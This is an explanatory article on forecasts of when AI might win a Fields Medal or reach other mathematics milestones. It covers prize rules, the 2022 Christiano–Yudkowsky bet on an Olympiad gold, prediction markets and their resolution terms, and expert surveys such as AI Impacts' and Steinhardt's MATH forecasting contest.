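# Forecasting when AI might win a Fields Medal or another major mathematics prize

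## The prizes, the three meanings of "an AI wins", and how such forecasts are made

The Fields Medal is the best-known award in mathematics, and since 2022 researchers, mathematicians and users of forecasting websites have staked money or their reputations on when artificial intelligence (AI) will do work that deserves one. Their forecasts cover increasingly difficult achievements: a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school pupils), a paper fit for a leading journal, a solution to a famous open problem, and the Fields Medal itself. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was announced in November 2026, but nobody has yet settled who, if anyone, will receive the $1 million prize for it. To understand such forecasts, readers need to know how the prizes work, which event the forecaster had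 in mind, and how to convert odds into probabilities.

### The Fields Medal and its richer neighbours

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide association of national mathematical bodies, awards the Fields Medal every four years at its congress, most recently in Philadelphia in July 2026 and next in 2030 and 2034. The medal recognises "outstanding mathematical achievement for existing work and for the promise of future achievement", according to IMU's *Fields Medal*. The union's Executive Committee picks a jury, normally chaired by the union's president, and asks it to choose at least two medallists, with a strong preference for four. Only the chair's name is public before the ceremony. The 2026 medals went to Hong Wang, Yu Deng, John Pardon and Jacob Tsimerman. Each medallist receives 15,000 Canadian dollars, or about US$10,600, according to Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields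 Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians* (2026).

Under the union's rule, a candidate's 40th birthday "must not occur before January 1st of the year of the ...", so the usual description, "under 40", is not quite right. Someone born on 1 January 1990 can win in 2030, at 40, while someone born a day earlier had a last chance in 2026, at 36. The committee that reviewed prizes for the IMU (2016) called this dependence on birth year a significant issue, but saw no practical remedy beyond encouraging juries to consider it. One of its eight members wanted a softer limit, under which Andrew Wiles, who completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 41, could have had a medal. The other seven kept the rule, partly because it sets the medal apart from prizes with far more money.

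Three of those richer prizes also come up in forecasts about AI. The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters awards the Abel Prize every year, usually for a life's work and with no age limit. The Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, funded by technology billionaires, is worth $3 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, has offered $1 million since 2000 for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, under its own rules.

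### Three different events

A headline about an AI winning a Fields Medal can refer to any of these:

- The IMU names an AI system as a medallist.
- The IMU gives the medal to a person for mathematics that an AI system largely did.
- An AI system produces Fields-level work, meaning mathematics that would be strong grounds for a Fields Medal if a person under 40 had done it, whether or not anyone receives a prize.

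An AI system could be named as a winner only if mathematicians decided that the medal's purpose allowed it, and they could refuse however capable the system was. The age limit would hardly matter, since a model trained in 2028 would not turn 40 until 2068. The main obstacle is the understanding that medals go to people. The 2016 committee was unanimous that Fields Medals "are to reward individuals and should not be shared", and its appendix lists the argument that the union's prizes "are for people, not particular pieces of work". The committee also discussed what to do if a group of mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis. It declined to write an exception into the guidelines and expected whoever was president at the time to consult colleagues and former presidents. Its members had a team of humans in mind, so the union has even less guidance for a proof by a machine.

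A person who relied heavily on AI could win a medal without any change to the rules. The jury would consider the person's whole record and might not know how much of it came from a machine. Crediting machines has been awkward since the field began. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a student project page at Swarthmore College, reports that the makers of a 1950s theorem-proving program listed the program as co-author of a short article, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was evidently unwilling to publish.

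Any one of the three events can happen without the others. If a company's system proves a great conjecture with no mathematician involved, or with one who is 45, there would be Fields-level work but no medal, much as with Wiles. If a young mathematician supplies the decisive ideas and an AI system does most of the labour, including writing nearly all of the proof, that person could win, but it would be a stretch to credit the system with Fields-level work. The IMU could also name a system as a winner as a gesture, because it is useful to thousands of mathematicians, even if it has proved no theorem of that rank. This looks unlikely given the 2016 committee's views, but it is conceivable, and a carelessly worded bet would pay out on it.

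Even when a result does earn a medal, the medal comes later. Wang's best-known result, a proof with Joshua Zahl of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, dates from 2025, as Howlett reports in *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals* (2026). Deng and his co-authors released their main papers on the equations of fluids in 2024 and 2025. Pardon had made his name with a theorem about knots in 2010, as a 21-year-old undergraduate. The gap can be as short as a year or so, but not much shorter, because winners are chosen well before the ceremony. Deng learned of his medal in January 2026, six months ahead. A proof that appears in the spring of 2030 will almost certainly be too late for that year's medals, and the next ones will be awarded in 2034.

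Fields Medals are awarded only at a congress, so the chance that one has gone to an AI system, or to a person for a system's work, is the same by the end of 2030 as by the end of 2033. An AI system could do Fields-level work at any time, so a person can consistently think such work by 2030 quite likely and a medal by 2030 very unlikely.

### Bets, markets, platforms and surveys

Betting on a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written terms that decide whether it ends in yes or no. For a medal, the terms mostly need to specify which of the events above counts. Fields-level work is harder to define because no official body certifies it, so the terms need a substitute, such as a named judge, acceptance by a particular journal, or a list of problems. They may also require the work to be autonomous, meaning done without mathematical guidance from a person, though the wording of this requirement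 varies between bets. A milestone is an achievement with terms clear enough for people to date it and bet on it.

The simplest instrument is a private bet, in which two people agree on terms, stakes and perhaps a referee. At odds of 3:1 against, the person who backs the event risks $1 to win $3, and breaks even if the event has a probability of 1/(3 + 1) = 25%. In general, odds of a:b against correspond to a probability of b/(a + b). A bet only gives bounds on what each side believes. The backer presumably puts the chance above 25% and the opponent puts it below, but the backer might believe 30% or 90%. People also bet for publicity or to make a point.

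In a prediction market, people bet against a crowd instead of a single opponent. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of 30%. On real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful. For events years away, this reading needs a correction for interest. At 4% interest, a dollar due in four years is worth about 85 cents today, so a trader who thinks the probability is 30% should pay only about 26 cents, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

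Play-money markets, such as Manifold, the best known, mainly use a currency with no cash value. Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and the writer usually judges the outcome too. As a result, the site has markets on mathematical milestones too obscure for a real-money exchange, often with few traders and loose terms.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has no trading. Users enter a probability, or a probability distribution over possible dates, and the site combines their answers into a community prediction that gives recent answers more weight. Users stake their public track records. Expert surveys reach people who would never open an account on such a site, including many mathematicians, but the respondents risk nothing, often answer only once, and may interpret a vague question differently.

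### Keeping score in bits

Once a question has resolved, one can ask who forecast it better. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened receives log2(p). If a rival gave the same outcome probability q, the difference between the two is

log2(p) − log2(q) = log2(p/q) bits.

A one-bit lead therefore means that a forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Suppose forecaster A gives some milestone a 40% chance and forecaster B gives it 10%. If it happens, A leads by log2(0.40/0.10) = 2 bits. If it doesn't, B leads by log2(0.90/0.60), or about 0.58 bits. B's lead is smaller because both forecasters thought the milestone was more likely not to happen.

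Under this score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is r but reports p has an expected score of r·log2(p) + (1 − r)·log2(1 − p), which is largest when p = r. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity.

A reader who began with equal confidence in A and B, and took their probabilities at face value, should favour A by four to one after a 2-bit result in A's favour. A single question seldom shifts confidence that far. Even if A's 40% is exactly right, A's expected lead is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.58, which is less than half a bit. Bits from several questions add up, but milestones in mathematics tend to be reached or missed together. If progress is fast, a forecaster who simply expected that will gain on all of them at once, which is closer to one correct judgement than to five.

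### What Lean checks

Human referees can take years to decide whether a long proof is correct, and a bet may have to wait for them. Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof so that software checks every step, shortens the wait. Carnegie Mellon University's *From Proof to Program* describes the translation of mathematics into such a "precise, computer-verifiable language", which mathematicians call formalization. The software accepts a proof only if each step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms and from definitions and results it has already checked. When five researchers first described Lean in a 2015 paper, they were its only developers and users, according to the University of Bonn's *Skolem Award for Floris van Doorn*; its mathematical library has since drawn more than 500 contributors. The 2026 Philadelphia congress served as a forum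 on how Lean and AI are shaping mathematics, as the Simons Foundation's *From AI to Fields Medals* (2026) notes. Lean checks only that the formal statement has been proved. People still have to confirm that this statement is the conjecture they meant, and mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is important.

### A forecast of 1957 and a prize that nobody won

The best-known early forecast of this kind set a deadline but no resolution criteria. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell. It was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and the forecast is reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). It predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an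 important new mathematical ..." and that a computer would be world chess champion. Simon and Newell admitted that examples of successful programs were "still very few". In a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman sarcastically offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In their reply, also a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell took him to be charging that their forecasts were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Fortune (1958) wrote more cautiously that a computer might "someday" prove a brand-new theorem.

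The chess forecast was thirty years early, a figure everybody can agree on because a computer beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. The theorem forecast is harder to judge. Ten years passed without a computer discovering a theorem that mathematicians remember as important. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer, but they devised the plan and the machine worked through the cases. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins problem, an old question in algebra, largely by itself, though few would consider that result as important as the four colour theorem. Whether either result fulfilled the forecast depends on what Simon and Newell meant by "discover" and "important", which they had not specified.

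In January 1984 the Fredkin Foundation, the charity of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, announced $100,000 for the first computer to make a major mathematical discovery, on condition that some of the pivotal ideas came from the program and were not implicit in it at the start. This is probably the award that *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, a page of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), calls the Leibniz Prize. Its criteria required a result good enough for one of the society's established prizes "or even a Fields Medal", with the computer as more than a "mere auxiliary". A written standard close to Fields-level work therefore existed four decades before the current bets. The society lists winners for the two lesser Fredkin prizes, which honoured foundational work and promising research in automatic theorem proving, but none for the Leibniz Prize, and the funding has since ended.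 AMS's *Milestone Prize for Foundational Work in Formal Verification* (2026) describes the return of one of the lesser awards, the Milestone Prize, in 2026 with new funding. It pays $5,000 a year to the named authors of work on the computer checking of proofs.

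## The 2022 bet on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, gave different probabilities that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. They staked no money, but the winner would get what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning a somewhat better claim to be believed next time. The two had been arguing since November 2021 about how AI progress would unfold, and this was one of the few questions on which their views led to clearly different forecasts.

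Olympiad contestants attempt six problems over two days, three per day, with four and a half hours each day. Graders award up to seven points per proof, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. According to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven.

### The terms

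Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) borrows from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. In at least one year from 2022 to 2025, a system built before that year's Olympiad had to be able to win gold there within the challenge's time limits. The Grand Challenge also required developers to make the system open source before the first day. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction false even if the technology existed. He stood by his figure only for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. The two men's predictions therefore differed slightly, which began to matter once other people were trading on the bet.

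Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the four Olympiads. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. He mainly believed that machines would fail on the hardest and least routine problems. He considered gold a noisier target because some years' problems happen to suit a program and the bet allowed four attempts.

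A former silver medallist, who had since served on the jury of a harder contest, replied that the gap between the two events was wider than the estimates of 8% and 4% implied. He argued that programs could already solve most geometry problems mechanically, and that in a year like 2015 a specialised solver might score 35 of the 42 points while still being far from able to solve the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics. In 2025, AI systems scored 35 points and failed to solve the sixth problem, which was again in combinatorics, but they were general language models rather than the specialised solvers he had in mind.

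### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Christiano gave a gold medal an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% when scoring the bet. A gold would put Yudkowsky ahead by log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, while no gold would put Christiano ahead by log2(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. Christiano had first invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number, which would have gained Yudkowsky more if he was right and lost him more if he was wrong.

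On average, neither man stood to gain much. If 8% was exactly right, Christiano's expected lead was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. If 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky's was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. The better forecaster would need twenty or more independent bets of this kind to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

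Christiano's post originally concluded from the score that someone who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky double weight after a gold, or give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if none came. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano moved the rule to a footnote and largely conceded the point. He wrote that each of them had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours, whereas people really want to know whose general picture of AI is better.

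### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also wrote down beforehand how losing would change his mind. A gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden rather than gradual rise in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. And he would have to admit that his error bars were too narrow, since he thought he understood the near future well enough to be surprised by a gold.

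A gold medal would have raised Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating gold as twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, four Olympiads without one should have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

He also gave reasons for caution. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and so little money had gone into the field that a jump there would be weak evidence about jumps in areas with heavy investment. A silver or bronze medal, which he considered perhaps 20% likely, would not change his view at all. If AI won gold in some years without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but by somewhat less.

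### Prices before July 2025

A reader of the post opened a play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was to resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an early trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. He thought the trade was a bargain but complained that it would tie up his play money for years. Even 40% was five times Christiano's figure. Scored against the outcome, the 40% price beats Christiano's forecast by 2.3 bits and Yudkowsky's by 1.3. But a price that one trader can move by 18 points is hardly a consensus, and other traders had little reason to correct it if their play money would be tied up for years too.

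Other forecasters took longer to expect an early gold. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces median forecasts, apparently from Metaculus, of the year an AI would first win gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Christiano's 8% chance of a gold by 2025 looks unremarkable next to the 2043 median. He was uneasy about being the more contrarian party to the bet.

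The biggest move on Manifold came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had solved four of that year's six problems, a silver-medal score. Manifold shows a 20-percentage-point rise beside a comment about a retracted article that had leaked the news, and a 30-point rise beside the announcement. Even with a higher score, the systems would have exceeded the bet's time limits, because they needed up to three days for some problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, but this was not an obstacle because Christiano had accepted formal proofs, according to a trader on Manifold.

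In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. This could have counted against Christiano's 4% forecast, but his rule made problem 3 the hardest that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. Epoch AI found that its proof of problem 6 applied the given property repeatedly, in a long case-by-case argument that people would find tedious to read. Problem 3 couldn't be solved this way.

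By the end of January 2025, soon after OpenAI had shown its o3 reasoning model, the price was about 85%, which one trader on Manifold called "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". Traders then raised doubts again, pointing out that there had been little recent news of AlphaProof, that it had been weak in combinatorics, and that leading language models had scored under 5% on the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of similar format. The price was still 82% in May, but one forum commenter put it at about 40% just before the results in July. If that is right, the January price scored about 1.1 bits better than the July price, and the crowd's forecast got worse as the event approached.

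### Five problems out of six

The 2025 Olympiad took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, records that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Three former medallists graded each proof and agreed on the scores. Wei added that in 2021 he had forecast that AI would score only 30% on MATH, a much easier set of problems, by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

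Google followed two days later with an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5, failed on problem 6 and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. A smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs.

Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI arranged its own grading and announced its result on the weekend of the closing ceremony, while companies that cooperated with the organisers had agreed to wait. Critics accused OpenAI of taking attention away from the pupils. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown replied that an Olympiad board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony. The bet did not depend on OpenAI's claim, because Google had an officially graded gold.

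The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued that results depend heavily on the conditions of the test. A pupil who might miss bronze could reliably win gold if the team leader gave the pupils days instead of hours, let all six work together, submitted only their best answers, or quietly withdrew the team if it did badly. He therefore declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed in advance. Mowshowitz accepted that this made it hard to compare AI systems with one another or with human contestants, but answered that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with almost every one of those advantages. Christiano's terms for the bet limited the time a system could take but did not limit how many attempts it could run in parallel.

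### Settling the bet

After OpenAI's announcement, a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wrote that the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but looked "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky. The Manifold price had reached 93%. A later commenter reported that the market had resolved YES, "with Paul confirming". The market's terms required only Paul's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won the one bit at stake.

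For much of the winter and spring, traders had worried that, under Yudkowsky's wording, a company could train a model in the autumn of 2025, test it on that July's problems and claim gold, although the solutions had been online for months. A sceptic on Manifold called the end-of-year deadline "nuts" for this reason, and objected that the market was biased towards YES because either man's word was enough to resolve it that way. Others argued over whether o3 would count if it earned gold on the 2024 problems. Christiano settled that argument in the market's comments before February 2025, saying that he would consider only results on the 2025 Olympiad from a system built before it, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. Both companies announced their results within a week of the exam, which left little time to train on leaked solutions.

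Nobody seems to have insisted on the open-source condition. Neither OpenAI nor Google had released its system, so the Grand Challenge remained unclaimed. Yudkowsky had rejected the open-source condition from the start, and Christiano's restatement of the bet mentioned only "time controls etc." without defining "etc."

The 4% forecast also came out in Christiano's favour. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and no system solved it. He earned no bits for this because Yudkowsky never gave a number. The result still affects how far Christiano should have updated, because he had promised a smaller update than the one to 40% if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. Mowshowitz thought the outcome "not super clear cut" for the same reason. He also noted that by July 2025 many people were far above 40% for transformative AI by 2040, and some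 gave 40% for dates like 2029.

### The same gold, YES and No

Several other questions about an Olympiad gold were open at the same time, and small differences in wording led to opposite outcomes. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required a reliable report within a month of the contest, human time limits and no internet, but did not limit computing power. Its price was 77% in April 2025 and 52% at a later reading before it settled. The July results appear to meet all its conditions. The mathematics entry in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which covers several school sciences, had settled at YES by 22 July.

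Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on 29 July. Its creator relied on MathArena, a project that tests released models on new contest problems, which had found none of them close to gold. A trader objected that a new preprint claimed a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use. The creator refused to count that result because the model had been given hints after the solutions were public. He promised to pay YES bettors double their lost winnings if a prompting method for the existing models earned gold on the 2025 problems and then, unchanged, earned gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems.

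The most heavily traded market was Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which drew about $1 million. Under the first sentence of its rules, the market would resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. The rules then listed two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a separate prize for open-source systems. A win shown by either source would be enough for Yes, but neither had a winner to declare. In the last recorded trades, buyers paid 99.9 cents for No, so the market almost certainly resolved No, even though Manifold had resolved the same event as YES five months earlier.

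This also explains most of a price gap between prediction markets before the contest. A trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money contracts were about open-source AI. If so, both prices could have been reasonable, and a reader who took 30% as real-money traders' estimate of the chance that AI could reach gold would have been badly misled.

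Two Metaculus questions asked when a model that other people can run would win gold. Such models usually arrive months after a laboratory's private result. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at one stage had a community prediction of June 2026, with the middle half of forecasts between March 2025 and June 2028. It was still open in November 2025, four months after closed systems had reached gold. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* asked about large language models (LLMs), and in March 2025 its 15 forecasters had a median of 21 November 2025.

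### Did the gold teach anything?

Within three weeks of the announcements, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about what AI could do, because of bad luck with the problems. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On his scale, a 5 is very easy by Olympiad standards, a 25 is medium and a 50 is brutal. The five problems the systems solved rate 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the one they missed rates 50. An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had only one, of a kind seen only twice before since 2000.

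Earlier systems had already solved problems harder than those five. Google had reported in May that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the problem rated 25 when given several attempts. It was therefore already known that AI's ability lay somewhere between medium and brutal problems. The proofs also mostly used the obvious approach. Problem 3, for instance, becomes manageable once one tries prime numbers in the condition it states. Epoch AI was impressed by the systems' reliability, since they had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

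Epoch makes a strong case about the hardest problems AI could solve, but a weaker one that the solved problems required nothing new, because Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people. None of the public models that MathArena tested solved Problem 1, the easiest of the six for humans. The gold-level systems did solve it, but with paragraphs of algebra where Chen's solution needs one sentence of geometric insight.

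Before the contest, Epoch AI had also forecast a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold if Google released a result for it. It expected the best language model to solve about three problems, and gave only a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Language models then solved problem 3, partly by luck, since that problem was unusually easy in 2025. But Greg Burnham, who wrote the forecasts, said he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. He is a careful forecaster, so a result he gave a 5% chance should have taught him something, even if mainly about speed and reliability.

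Claims of perfect scores followed at the 2026 Olympiad. A perfect score requires solving the hard problems, so the main complaint about the 2025 results does not apply. If the claims hold up under exam conditions, AI has also achieved the feat to which Christiano gave a 4% chance, though one year too late for his forecast. The claims count against the view that problem 6 was a lasting barrier, but they do not refute Epoch's reading of the earlier medals. Epoch took the failure on problem 6 to rule out only extremely rapid progress, and its forecast had allowed that creative or harder solutions might come "next year".

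A total of 42 points doesn't show how far the 2026 results go beyond earlier ones. Epoch's method would be to compare the hardest problems with the one rated 40 for difficulty that AlphaProof solved in 2024, and to read the proofs to see whether the systems found an idea or worked laboriously through cases. Tao's questions about time, parallel attempts and unreported failures still apply. Traders also faced a familiar risk, because Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* kept the previous year's resolution sources. Even so, Yes traded at 82 cents in June 2026.

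## What surveys and expert panels expected

Early forecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad years later than one did, and AI researchers gave similarly late dates in surveys for much harder mathematics. The surveys reached hundreds or thousands of specialists rather than the few who choose to bet, and in one series researchers answered the same question in surveys several years apart.

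### Theorems and open problems

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reports the first survey, from May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 352 replied. The team asked 31 of them when AI would "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals", a task that included thinking up the theorems. Their combined forecast was an even chance within 43.4 years, or by about 2059. Another question, answered by 45 respondents, was when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates. They gave this an even chance within 33.8 years, or by about 2050.

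To get these dates, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, such as the years by which the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The same method gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, so respondents expected research mathematics to be among the last tasks automated.

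AI Impacts repeated the theorem question in 2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, a response rate of 15%. The paper's journal version gives 738 respondents for the 2022 survey. The year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047.

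The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of proving publishable theorems within 22 years, or by about 2045. That is 14 years earlier than the 2016 answer, and it is based on around 250 estimates, compared with 31 in 2016. A harder task in the 2023 survey was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents gave this an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. These two mathematical tasks had the latest dates of all 39 tasks in the survey, later than wiring a new house (17 years) or researching and writing a good machine-learning paper (19 years).

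The forecast date for a machine solving an open problem is three years later than the date for machines outperforming people at everything. This is odd but not quite a contradiction, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them has solved.

Whether AI can now do the theorem task is disputed. In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). After news that AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems, she decided that her prediction had failed, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous. Even an accepted paper would not be enough for the AI Impacts task, which requires a system to produce such theorems routinely and to choose them itself.

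The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, so the proof announced in November 2026 bears on the other forecast. If the proof stands, and if the system needed no human help, AI did in about three years what respondents gave an even chance of happening within 27. The task would have become feasible even earlier under the survey's definition, which was that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

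A forecast of an even chance by 2050 still includes some chance of an early arrival. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, four years after the survey. A proof in 2026 would therefore be strong evidence against the 2023 respondents' forecast, but weaker evidence than the gap between 2026 and 2050 suggests.

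### Two ways of asking the same thing

AI Impacts asked its timing questions in two forms. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the event would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent person would give compatible answers to the two forms.

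Answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed an effect in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight both equally.

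Forecasts also depended on whether the question asked about "tasks" or "occupations". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at lower cost was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. These dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, because respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

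The mathematical questions were asked in the same two forms, so the 22-year estimate for publishable theorems may combine two quite different answers. The 17-year gap between the forms is also larger than the 14 years by which the theorem date moved between 2016 and 2023. That movement may still reflect a real change in expectations, since both surveys mixed the forms in the same way. But researchers' expectations for a given task are best read as a range at least a decade wide.

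### A contest about contest problems

Questions about a score on a fixed test avoid much of this vagueness. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, released by Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2021 the group opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, with $5,000 in prizes per question. Forecasters predicted the best score by any AI system on MATH, and on each of three other benchmarks, at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025.

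When the forecasting contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Their forecast for 2025 was just over 50%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Progress was also much faster than forecast on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but somewhat slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

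The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published its model a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasters would still have misjudged the pace of progress, but the official score for 2022 would not have shown it.

Hypermind's interface limited how widely a forecaster could spread a prediction, which may explain the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used a tool without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% in 2026, even with four more years of progress.

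Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin because no such researchers had registered forecasts in advance. He relied on his own expectations, which were low even though he thought he expected faster progress than most colleagues did, and on a remark that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

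Steinhardt then registered his own forecast for June 2023. The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he attributes part of the specialists' better showing that year to effort. His earlier impression of them came from hallway conversations, whereas the new forecasts were formal and carried a small financial incentive. Specialists who register a forecast may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

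The contest's forecast for 2025 was far too low. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the best score by the start of 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%.

### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people picked for their record of accurate forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first gave that name to the most accurate 2% of participants in an earlier geopolitical forecasting tournament. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, on subjects from nuclear war to climate technology, and 38 of the questions had known outcomes by 2025.

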